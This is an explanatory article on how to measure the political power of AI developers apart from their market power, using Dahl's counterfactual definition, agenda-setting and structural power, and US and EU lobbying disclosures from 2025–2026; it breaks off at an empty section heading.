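# How to measure the political power of AI developers separately from their market power

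## What political power is and how it differs from market power

The political power of an AI developer is its ability to change what governments, officials or voters do, compared with what they would have done otherwise. AI developers are the companies that build and release large general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral. Market power is a firm's ability to set prices or terms because its customers have few alternatives. A firm can have either kind of power without the other, though public debate often confuses them. A company that makes 90% of a country's zip fasteners can raise its prices but may have no influence over the government. In an opinion column for ThePrint, *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, wrote that heads of government at the 2026 G7 summit received executives from OpenAI,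 Anthropic and DeepMind almost as peers. He also observed that no company yet monopolizes AI.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Merger control and break-ups reduce a firm's power over its customers, while lobbying registers and limits on political spending address its influence over lawmakers. If a ministry gives in to a company because nobody on its staff can evaluate an AI model, hiring engineers may do more good than either approach. A legislator who knows only that a company is "too powerful" cannot tell which of these remedies to vote for. Competition authorities need to know where their remit stops, since influence over a parliament is not in itself a harm to competition. Media regulators have to decide whether chatbots that answer questions about the news need rules like those for broadcasters. Journalists and researchers need evidence that holds up when a company disputes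 it.

### Market power and its usual measures

Market share, a firm's portion of all sales in a market, is the simplest measure of market power, but it depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. A developer may serve most of the people who use chatbots at home but collect only a small part of what businesses pay for access to models.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Four developers with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 and the index rises to 3,400. Ten equal firms would give 1,000, and a monopolist 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

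The markup of price over cost is the measure closest to the definition of market power. Economists usually express it as the Lerner index, which is price minus marginal cost (the cost of serving one more unit), divided by price. A developer that charges $10 for an amount of text that costs $4 to generate scores (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6. A firm that cannot charge above marginal cost scores 0. The index needs careful interpretation for AI developers because training a model costs a great deal before the first sale, so a company can earn a high margin on each answer while losing money overall.

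Suppose that the developer with 40 per cent of the market persuades a committee chair to strike an audit requirement from a bill. On the day of the vote, its share is still 40 per cent, the HHI is still 3,000 and the price of its model is unchanged, because these numbers measure sales and prices rather than votes or rules. The missing clause may lower the developer's costs or keep rivals out some years later, and economists have theories about how market and political power increase each other. The numbers can also change when nothing political has happened. For example, the HHI rises when a large firm wins customers with a better model, regardless of the firm's political influence.

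### Dahl's definition

A measure of political power has to start from somebody's decision. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), still the usual starting point in political science, Robert Dahl imagined a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over traffic, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who turns the same traffic off its normal course does have power over it. The two cases differ in the counterfactual, which is what the drivers would have done without an order.

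Dahl turned this into a subtraction. Call the actor A, the person or body on the receiving end B, and the response in question x. Then the amount of A's power is

M = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the probability that B does x when A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does x when A does not. In one of Dahl's illustrations the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television and 0.1 if the president stays silent, which gives 0.3. In another, a student has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. Threatened with a failing grade, the student reads it with probability 0.99, and the professor's power over that piece of holiday reading is 0.98.

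Suppose an AI developer opposes a bill requiring outside audits of its models. Legislators will soften the bill with probability 0.6 if the firm lobbies and 0.4 if it does not. The firm's measured power is the difference, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Over a hundred such bills, legislators would soften about twenty more if the firm lobbied than if it did not.

The same figures show why a single case proves little. Of the sixty bills that legislators soften after lobbying, they would have softened about forty anyway. If a reporter finds one bill that the firm fought and the legislature then weakened, the chance that the lobbying made the difference is one in three (0.2 / 0.6), assuming that lobbying never backfires. A firm that gets its way 95 per cent of the time has no power in Dahl's sense if it would have got its way just as often without lobbying.

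M runs from 1, where B always does what A asks and would never have done it otherwise, down to −1. Dahl thought negative values were worth keeping, and gave the example of a father who asks his son to mow the lawn and reliably finds that the son goes swimming instead. A developer would also score below zero if its attack advertisements rallied voters to the candidate it attacked.

Dahl also set two conditions that are easy to check and rule out many false leads. A must act before B responds, and there must be some connection between A and B through which A could influence B. A company president whose new policies all win instant compliance seems powerful, but less so if the head of sales proposed each one beforehand. For an AI firm, the equivalent check is to compare the dates of its meetings and submissions with the dates of the drafts.

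The trouble is p₂. Nobody sees the same bill both with and without the lobbying, and few records show which actors sat a fight out. Dahl met this problem in a study, with two colleagues, of thirty-four US senators who served from 1946 to 1954, and part of the answer was algebra. Let a senator's power when working for a bill be the probability that it passes then, minus the probability that it passes when the senator does nothing. Let the power when working against a bill be the matching difference in the probability of defeat. Add the two and the "does nothing" terms cancel, which leaves

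M* = P(bill passes | senator for) − P(bill passes | senator against).

If bills pass 70 per cent of the time when a senator supports them and 30 per cent of the time when the senator opposes them, M* is 0.4. The measure looks well suited to AI developers, which tend to take sides.

Dahl's measure of senators' influence has a defect that he named the problem of the chameleon. The study had to use each senator's final vote as a stand-in for what the senator had done beforehand. A senator with no influence who correctly guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would therefore rank highest. So would a developer that endorses bills once they are certain to pass. Dahl kept the measure despite this defect. Researchers who have to use a defective measure can compare it with his formal definition of power to see how it is defective.

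### What a statement about power has to contain

Dahl considered a statement like "Company A has power over Congress" nearly empty. A fuller statement names the bases of the power (the resources A can draw on), the means by which A uses them, the scope (which of Congress's actions A can affect) and the amount, which later writers also call the degree. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a composite measure, applies this scheme to the companies, governments, universities and civil groups around AI. It adds the domain (how many others are subject to the power, and how important they are) and the costs to either side. The economist John Harsanyi raised the issue of costs in 1962, and Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* calls it a neglected but vital part of the subject.

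For the developer with the audit bill, the bases might be money, technical staff and a well-known product. The means are its lobbyists' visits and its testimony. The scope is the audit clause and perhaps the definitions section, but probably not abortion or farm subsidies. The degree is 0.2, and the domain is one state legislature. The cost to the firm is a lobbying bill and some goodwill, and the cost to a legislator of going along might be an angry editorial. If two firms have the same M on the same clause but one spends ten times as much to get it, they are hardly equally powerful.

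Dahl saw no valid way to combine these dimensions (scope, number of people and change in probability) on one scale. He could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon with near certainty, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit, but this doesn't establish which of them had more power. He thought that any comparison had to rest on a judgement, made for the purpose at hand, that the cases were alike. Swaying forty-nine undergraduates, for example, is a different achievement from swaying forty-nine senators. A ranking of AI developers is therefore safest when it compares them on the same kind of decision by the same kind of body.

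Dahl's definition is also broad because he used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) reserves "power" for cases where B gives way from fear of a penalty, and uses "authority" for cases where B complies because the request is reasonable by B's own values. In this sense, an official who drops a technical rule after a developer's engineers show that it cannot work is responding to authority, while one who drops it to avoid an attack advertisement is responding to power. M can be the same for both. Bachrach and Baratz held that an observer can often infer the motive from close study of the case, much as courts infer intent, but they conceded that this is harder than counting outcomes. Dahl's broad definition is therefore more practical for measurement, but under it a high M is not evidence of wrongdoing.

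One actor can gain political power without another losing it. Mukunda's column, by contrast, treats power as zero-sum, so that if AI executives sit as equals at a summit, the people who represent everyone else have less of it. Baldwin argued in *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015) that Dahl's concept is not zero-sum and does not require compulsion. Two developers that lobby for the same clause can each make its adoption more likely. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, describe states and AI firms that strengthen each other, as when a government subsidizes a domestic developer and the developer supplies it with surveillance or military systems. A measure that assumed a fixed stock of power, divided into shares like a market, would miss such cases.

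### Agendas, wants and anticipated reactions

In his best-known application of these ideas, a 1961 study of New Haven, Dahl examined who prevailed on issues that came up for decision. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that some issues never come up, because the dominant values, accepted procedures and existing balance of power keep a grievance from becoming a public question. They called this "nondecision-making". Their example is a small town that two sociologists described under the name of Springdale. Its school administrators had real complaints but said nothing, because they knew that the town's leaders held rural values, that non-professionals held the leading posts and that the town settled everything by unanimous vote.

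Bachrach and Baratz answered the objection that nobody can observe a non-event by arguing that an investigator can observe the grievance and the rules and habits that suppress it. For AI policy, this suggests comparing the proposals that researchers and advocacy groups have published, or that other countries have enacted, with those that reached a committee. A gap between the two does not show who caused it, since legislators also drop ideas for lack of time or interest.

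Counting wins and losses can also mislead when someone controls the agenda. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, a study of employers and the early American welfare state, describe policies as points on a line, with two actors who prefer opposite ends. Suppose the line runs from 0 (no rules for AI) to 10 (a licence for every model), and a developer prefers 0 while a consumer group prefers 10. If the legislature considers only options 2 and 3 and picks 3, the consumer group wins the vote. But both options are close to what the developer wanted, and whoever kept 6, 7 and 8 from being considered had far more effect on the policy than whoever won the vote.

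Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, added in 1974 that the powerful may shape what people want, so that no grievance arises. Textbooks call this the third face of power, after winning open conflicts and controlling the agenda. It is the hardest of the three to establish, because people with no complaint may simply be content. Lukes originally held that power is always exercised against the interests of those subject to it, which requires researchers to say what those people's real interests are. By Baldwin's account, Lukes withdrew this claim in 2005, conceding that teaching, parenting and seat-belt rules are exercises of power that can benefit the people subject to them. Researchers can avoid the question of interests by comparing the opinions of people who used a developer's product with those of similar people who did not, and leaving the reader to judge whether the change was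 good for them.

Baldwin argues that Dahl's abstract definition covered all three faces from the beginning, and that Dahl's critics mistook one of the working measures in the New Haven study for the concept itself. Lukes grants that the 1957 definition covers the other faces, but finds it too broad to guide research. The breadth is useful for measurement, though, because the response x can be "the committee votes for the amendment", "the committee holds a hearing" or "a voter comes to think audits pointless", and M = p₁ − p₂ applies to each.

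The formula has more trouble with officials who give way before anyone asks. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in 1937 as the rule of anticipated reactions. AI spending in American elections is a current example. Mukunda reports that "AI billionaires" spent more than $29 million on one Democratic primary in New York in 2026, with firms or their executives backing different candidates. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed, so on a count of wins the money achieved little. Mukunda argues that every politician now knows what opposing the industry may bring, and that "Fear can do its work for you." This is a columnist's inference, and the column doesn't show that any legislator changed a vote because of the race. But the simple subtraction would get such an effect wrong.

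Suppose that legislators have watched such a race and now soften the audit bill with probability 0.6 whether or not the developer's lobbyist calls. Then p₁ equals p₂, and the measured power of lobbying is zero. But suppose they would have softened the bill with probability 0.25 if the firm had been known not to care about audits. Compared with that case, the firm's power is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. This second measure varies what the firm wants instead of what it does. Dahl made the same change in 1976, crediting his former student Jack Nagel, when he redefined power in terms of A's preferences so that the definition could cover anticipated reactions.

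A developer that asks only for what it expects to get can also build a record of success that makes it look stronger than it is. Bachrach and Baratz mention a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority already likes, so his perfect record shows no power over Congress. Hacker and Pierson conclude that an analyst must establish what a group wanted before the bargaining began, because its public position may already be a concession to circumstances.

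### Instrumental and structural power

Instrumental power covers everything a company does on purpose to sway officials, such as lobbying, donating and placing its people in government. Structural power is the influence a company has because officials need its investment, products or expertise, even if it asks for nothing. The political economist Charles Lindblom, who called the market a prison for policy makers, gave the classic account of structural power in the 1970s. He argued that private firms decide where to invest and whom to employ, and voters punish governments for a bad economy, so politicians protect profits without any prompting.

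Critics answered that governments pass many laws that business dislikes, so they must have considerable room to act. Hacker and Pierson kept the idea of structural power but treated it as variable. It depends on whether officials believe that investment will leave, so a firm that can move easily has more of it than one whose plant is hard to move. Structural power works as a signal but doesn't determine which policy a government adopts, so firms use lobbying to influence the wording of a bill. It operates only when a policy threatens profits, and firms often disagree about which policies do.

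They argue that employers had more structural power over the American states than over the federal government. Before the Great Depression, the states made most social policy, and state leaders who feared that employers would move next door kept reforms modest, often without much lobbying. The New Deal shifted the decisions to Washington. Employers could not leave the country as easily as they could leave a state, so they had to rely on direct pressure in a hostile political climate, and Congress passed the Social Security Act. By the same reasoning, an AI developer choosing a site for a data centre should have more structural power over a governor than over Congress, and less over either once the data centre is built.

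Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, has since argued that business has the most influence on technical matters that few voters follow. Much AI regulation fits that description, though public interest in AI has grown. *Institutional Sources of Business Power* (2020) adds another source of business power, which arises when the state hands public functions to private firms and over time finds it hard to take them back. A government that let developers certify the safety of their own models would create this kind of power.

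Singh and Reuel list the threat to relocate among the ways AI firms weaken state oversight, and point to Singapore, where the technology industry supplied 17.7 per cent of GDP in 2024. That figure covers a whole sector, so it shows that a government has reason to be careful with technology companies in general, but it is weak evidence of the structural power of any one AI developer. They add that states also have leverage, including the electricity grids that data centres depend on.

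Hacker and Pierson note that a firm with enough structural power has little need to lobby. A developer that spends almost nothing on lobbyists may therefore be politically weak, or it may be so necessary to the government that it has no reason to spend. Its lobbying disclosures will look the same in both cases.

### Resources, acts and effects

Many of these difficulties come from confusing what a firm could use, what it does, and what changes as a result. The resources a firm could use are what Dahl called bases of power, which are inert until somebody exploits them. Bachrach and Baratz warned against mistaking possession of the instruments of power for power itself. In their example, an armed sentry orders a uniformed man to halt. If the man is a soldier who obeys sentries on principle, the gun has had no effect.

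Pierson's lecture *Goodbye to Pluralism* (2015) reports that the top 0.01 per cent of American adults gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign money until the early 1990s and 40 per cent in 2012. Corporations and trade associations outspent unions and citizens' groups on lobbying by 22 to 1 in 1998 and later by 34 to 1. Yet most studies that looked for matching effects on policy found few, and one large study of lobbying found "virtually no linkage" between a group's resources and policy outcomes.

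Pierson believes that these researchers mostly looked in the wrong places, above all at recorded votes in Congress, which take place after agenda-setting has already shaped what comes to a vote. The argument has merit, but it can be used to excuse any null result by claiming that the power was exercised somewhere the study didn't look. Researchers can guard against this by stating beforehand where an effect would appear if it existed, such as in a committee's draft or in how strictly an agency enforces a rule, and accepting the result if they find no effect there.

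AI developers direct their influence at three targets. The first is regulation, meaning laws, rules and their enforcement. The second is governments, which buy from developers or host them and may come to depend on them. The third is information flows, the channels through which people learn about public affairs. Developers use different resources and actions to influence each target, and the effects also differ.

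| Target | What a firm could use | What it does | What changes as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Money, lobbyists, technical staff | Lobbies, drafts amendments, funds candidates | A clause, a vote, a bill that never gets a hearing |
| Governments | Products that agencies rely on, planned investment | Sets contract terms, offers or withholds service, courts a rival site | An agency drops a demand or never makes it |
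| Information flows | An audience that gets news and advice through its products | Ranks, summarizes, refuses or leaves out material | What people know, believe or vote for |

Evidence from one column does not establish a claim in another. Lobbying expenditure is an act, and the number of people who use a chatbot is a resource. To show that either changed a law or an opinion, a researcher needs an estimate of p₂, what would have happened without it.

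## Counting lobbying money, lobbyists and access

Lobbying is the best documented way AI developers try to influence governments, because many governments require lobbyists to report what they do. Researchers can use those reports to track what a company spent, which lobbyists it employed, which subjects they raised and which offices they approached. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a convenient example because it started lobbying only a few years ago and has since had several public disputes with the US government.

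### American federal filings

The main US law is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007. It applies to companies that employ their own lobbyists and to lobbying firms that work for clients. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) explains that an employee counts as a lobbyist only after contacting legislators, their aides or senior executive officials more than once, and only if lobbying takes up at least 20 per cent of the employee's working time in some three-month period. The employer must then register within 45 days of the second contact, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025). Guidance from the Clerk of the House exempts a company that spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter, and a lobbying firm need not register for a client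 that pays it $3,500 or less.

Those sums are so small that they rarely keep an AI developer off the register. The 20 per cent rule matters more. A chief scientist who spends one day a month with senators, about 5 per cent of their working time, does not count as a lobbyist, however persuasive the visits are.

A company registered to lobby files a report about three weeks after each quarter ends. The report gives one total for lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and lists the subjects of the lobbying (often with bill numbers), the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' names. Filers do not have to name the officials they met, give the meeting dates, or say whether they supported or opposed a bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*, the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate publish the reports and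 refer false ones to the US attorney in Washington.

Anthropic reported spending $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Its lobbyists dealt with both chambers of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Their subjects included export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement, an Energy Department research programme and AI in health care. The law requires only a total, with no breakdown by subject, so nobody outside the company can tell how much was spent on safety standards. The amount could be close to zero or close to the full $1.97 million. A researcher who needs a figure for one issue should give the total and label it an upper bound.

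Quarterly reports are also too coarse to test Dahl's condition that an actor must act before the other side responds. If a committee rewrote a clause in May, a filing for April to June cannot show whether the company's lobbyists called before or after the rewrite. Researchers have to get those dates from other sources, such as officials' calendars, public-records requests or interviews.

People commonly make two errors when they add up the filings. The first is missing some of a company's legal entities. Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube (Munis, 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*). OpenAI's for-profit company reported $620,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and its nonprofit parent another $150,000, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025). The second error is double counting. A company's own report must include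 what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money as income. If a developer reports $1,000,000, of which $300,000 went to two outside firms, its total is $1,000,000, not $1,300,000.

### Spending in 2026

Issue One, an American political reform group, adds up the filings each quarter. The table compares its totals with those in the Axios article. The second-quarter figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Munis published part of its first-quarter list, and the rest is in Tech Oversight's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026).

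| Company (US$ million) | Issue One, Q1 2026 | Issue One, Q2 2026 | Axios, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | nearly 6.0 | 5.99 |
| Alphabet (Axios: Google) | 4.13 | 5.3 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | about 3.0 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | nearly 2.0 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | not given |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The two counts agree on the younger companies, which have simple structures, but differ by $1.7 million on Alphabet, probably because of subsidiaries, since Axios gives a figure for Google alone. None of the large companies' totals covers only AI lobbying. Meta's lobbyists, for example, also worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy.

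The newer companies' lobbying spending has grown fast from a low base. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later. Meta's spending looks more seasonal. It fell from $8 million in the first quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying*, 2025) to $5.8 million in the third (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025), then rose to $7.1 million at the start of 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. That is slightly less than in the previous quarter and almost the same as a year earlier. It is safer to compare each quarter with the same quarter of the previous year.

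The watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year before. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's list gives only $4.42 million for the same three companies. POGO may have added outside firms' reports to the companies' own, which would produce a gap of this kind, or the two sources may differ in some other way. A trend needs figures from one consistent source, since comparing Issue One's second-quarter total with POGO's third-quarter total would show a rise of 70 per cent. Sources also differ on Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2025, which Axios gives as $1 million and the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded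 as it clashed with Trump administration* as $1.18 million.

### How the counting rule changes the total

*AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, published in March 2026 by the news and data service Bloomberg Government, calculates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025. The reporters searched lobbying firms' reports for keywords and added up the income on every report that matched. The keywords included "artificial intelligence" and "LLM", but also "internet of things", "self-driving" and "smart glasses". If a report covered AI, tax and patents, they counted all of its income, because filers don't split income by topic. They left out the reports that companies file for their own lobbying staff.

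These choices push the total in opposite directions. Suppose a developer pays an outside firm $200,000 to lobby on AI and three unrelated subjects, and spends $800,000 on its own staff, half of it for AI. Bloomberg's rule would count $200,000. An equal split across subjects would count $50,000 for the outside firm and $400,000 for the staff, or $450,000. The company's own filing would show $1,000,000. In practice, Bloomberg counts $1 million that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid to outside lobbyists in 2025, but the firm's own filings came to $1.44 million for the first half of that year alone.

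The $130 million also includes spending by lobbying clients that oppose AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to stop AI companies from training on music without permission, paid its lobbyists more than $1 million. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid registered lobbying firms more than Anthropic or Apple did. The total therefore reflects how contested AI is in Washington, but it is a poor measure of any one side's effort.

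Averages are just as easy to distort. For the first half of 2025, Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* reported $36 million from eight companies, or about $320,000 for each day that Congress was in session. A year later the group reported $41.8 million from a wider set of organizations, or more than $230,000 a day. The daily figure fell by more than a quarter because Issue One had switched from session days to calendar days. Per calendar day, the 2025 figure is about $199,000, and spending by the wider set rose by 10 per cent. The 2026 article also gives the period for the $41.8 million as April–June in its subtitle but January–June in its text. The second-quarter figures for the individual organizations add up to about $21.5 million, so January–June is correct.

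### Brussels, the states and other registers

The European Union keeps a Transparency Register, in which organizations that lobby its institutions estimate their yearly spending, usually as a range. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used it to calculate that business would spend at least €381.7 million on lobbying the EU in 2026, up 7.8 per cent on 2025. *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reports that they counted only the 173 companies and associations that declare €1 million or more, out of 17,501 on the register, so a developer that declared €900,000 would be left out. By the campaigners' count, digital companies are the highest-spending sector, at €73 million, and Meta is the highest-spending company, at more than €10 million.

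The sector total includes much more than the spending of the best-known firms. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) gives close to €10 million each for Amazon and Meta, €8 million for Apple, €7 million for Microsoft and €4.5 million for Google, a little under €40 million together. Companies estimate these sums themselves, and campaigners want a legally binding register that would penalize inaccurate entries.

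Evidence of access is better in Brussels than in Washington. Commissioners, their staff, senior Commission officials and the members of the European Parliament who steer legislation must publish their meetings with lobbyists. Researchers can count these meetings by company and date and see which official attended, which US filings don't show. Kitson reports a count by Emerce, a Dutch trade publication, of Commission meetings between 2025 and September 2026. American companies had 5.5 meetings per registered company and European ones 2.4. When Emerce left out American groups with a registered address in Europe, the ratio fell from more than two to 1.6. Much of the American lead therefore depends on which nationality one assigns to Google or Amazon.

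OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic were among the American companies with the most Commission meetings, although none is among the large spenders that Kitson lists. Officials may have proposed some of these meetings themselves. The Commission was putting its new AI law into effect in those years, and its staff had their own reasons to talk to the companies that build the models. Junior officials, who do much of the drafting, do not have to publish their meetings.

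Federal lobbying figures leave out spending reported on state registers. This is a serious omission for AI because state legislatures have been passing AI laws while Congress mostly has not. Munis reports that Anthropic and OpenAI backed rival bills in Illinois on what developers owe the public in the event of a catastrophe. Disclosure rules differ by state. Companies that lobby in California file quarterly spending reports with the secretary of state. In Wisconsin they also estimate how their lobbying effort was divided between bills, and in Colorado lobbyists disclose whether they support or oppose a bill. A researcher who wants to know what a developer spent for or against one clause will often learn more from state records than from federal ones. Wisconsin's rule also suggests that federal reports lack a breakdown by bill because of a political choice, not a technical obstacle.

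Britain's statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby ministers and the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients. A developer that lobbies through its own staff may not appear on it, so its absence is not evidence that it does no lobbying.

### Influence that the registers miss

Trade associations lobby for their members and file in their own names. TechNet reported spending $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice $60,000, but these reports don't show which member wanted what. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). An analyst can list each developer's memberships beside its own spending, but should not divide an association's total among its members, because a large member may dominate the association or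 ignore it.

Grants to think tanks and universities do not appear in lobbying reports, because paying for research is not a lobbying contact. Evidence of these grants is in the recipients' annual reports and donor lists, which vary greatly in detail.

Much advice about government also falls outside the legal definition of lobbying. The chief executive of TurbineOne, a defence AI company, told Bloomberg Government that it uses the firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its messaging. Forbes Tate is among the 20 largest earners from AI lobbying, but it is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees stay private. Contacts with candidates who hold no office also need not be reported, because those candidates are not covered officials. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has started a programme to advise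 presidential candidates on AI policy before the 2028 election. If one of them wins, the company's most valuable conversations may have happened before anyone had to report them.

Executives' own contacts with officials are probably the largest gap in lobbying filings. A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of the time lobbying will not appear by name in any filing. On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of the most advanced models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Issue One also points to the White House's advisory council on AI, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The disclosure law does not treat service on a federal advisory committee as lobbying. Researchers can compile a separate log of such contacts from White House schedules, photographs,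 press reports and court documents, but this is slow, and the log will always favour meetings that somebody wanted to publicise.

### Lobbyists and the revolving door

Counting lobbyists is an alternative to counting money. Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, up from 307 in the first. Of the 324, 111 worked for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Thirty-one worked for outside firms that represented two or more of the six companies. Headcounts can also mislead, because someone who gives a client a few hours a month counts as much as a full-time employee. Alphabet's number rose from 88 to 111 that quarter, which could reflect a larger campaign or a few contracts with firms that list many names.

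Newly listed lobbyists must disclose in the filings any senior government or congressional post they held in the previous 20 years, so a researcher can calculate what share of a developer's lobbyists came from government, and from which offices. That share needs to be compared with the usual share among corporate lobbyists. For example, 75 per cent would be unremarkable if the usual share were 70 per cent.

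Former officials also take jobs in which they never register as lobbyists. Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, counts at least two former Trump officials whom Anthropic appointed in 2026, one to its board and one to run its strategy for computing capacity. It counts at least three whom OpenAI hired for work such as strategy and special projects. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), published by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, is a running list for the previous administration. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), from the same group, argues that such hires help the industry get lax regulation and government contracts. That may be true, but a list of hires cannot establish it, because companies also hire officials for what they know. A former export-control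 official, for example, may be the best person to keep a developer within the law.

A useful list of moves from government to AI developers records each person's old office, new job, and dates of leaving and starting, and whether the old office decided anything that affected the company. It should also include moves from developers into government, because an employee who joins a ministry may bring the firm's outlook along, and none of the company's filings will show it.

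### What the money buys

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) is the classic sceptical paper on whether money buys policy. It starts from a puzzle posed by the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why firms don't spend far more on politics if money buys policy, given what is at stake. Defence companies and their staff gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in the 2000 elections, and the government awarded about $134 billion in defence procurement contracts that year. If the donations had won those contracts, the return would be far higher than on any ordinary investment, so either donations buy little or firms are passing up enormous profits.

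The three economists reviewed about forty studies of whether donations change legislators' votes. In three out of four tests, the effect was statistically insignificant or had the wrong sign. In their own analysis, the effect largely disappeared once they controlled for each legislator's stable views and constituency. They concluded that most political giving is more like taking part in politics than buying something. Their evidence covers campaign donations and recorded votes, so it bears only indirectly on lobbying, which often aims to change a bill's wording before any vote. But the puzzle of why companies spend so little on politics also applies to lobbying. Nvidia, worth $4.4 trillion in March 2026, reported $1.25 million of federal lobbying in a quarter when its export licences were at stake.

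For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the large lobbying study that Pierson's lecture cites, Baumgartner and colleagues drew a random sample of 98 issues from federal lobbying reports, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and tracked what happened to each issue. On most issues, policy had not changed four years later. The side that spent more on lobbying won only 52 per cent of the time, while the side with more former officials among its lobbyists won 63 per cent.

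The book offers two explanations. Rich and poor groups often take the same side, so the sides are more evenly matched than the individual groups. Existing policy also reflects earlier contests, which the wealthy may have won, and a study of policy changes would miss that advantage. AI policy has a different starting point, since there was little law to begin with. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI in the current session, by a count that POGO cites, and most bills die regardless of who lobbies against them. A developer that wants no new rules will therefore get its way nearly every time, and its lobbying budget will explain little of that success.

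There is firmer causal evidence on connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examined how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. The lobbyists kept their skills and knowledge, but the connection lost its value. Their revenue immediately fell by 24 per cent, or roughly $180,000 a year for the median lobbyist, and stayed down. Clients were evidently paying for access to a particular person as well as for expertise. This suggests that the number of former officials on a payroll whose old bosses are still in office is a better indicator than the total number of former officials. However, the study measures what clients will pay, and they may pay for access that has no effect on policy.

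Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) helps explain why firms keep paying for lobbying. Kang collected every energy policy proposed in the Congress of 2007–2008 and the energy industry's lobbying on them, then estimated a model in which firms on both sides choose how much to spend on changing a policy's chances. Spending had a statistically detectable but very small effect on those chances. The average return was still over 130 per cent because the policies were worth so much to the firms.

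Suppose a rule would cost a developer $500 million, and $1 million of lobbying lowers the chance of its adoption from 0.300 to 0.295. The expected gain is 0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million, a net return of 150 per cent. In Dahl's terms, the developer's power over that rule is only 0.005. Profitable lobbying is therefore not evidence of great influence, and no one could detect an effect of half a percentage point by observing a single rule. Kang's figures depend on the model's assumptions about how firms behave, and an old sector like energy may respond differently from a new one like AI. Even so, they show how lobbying can be worth the money to companies when political scientists find that its effects are weak.

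### When high spending signals weakness

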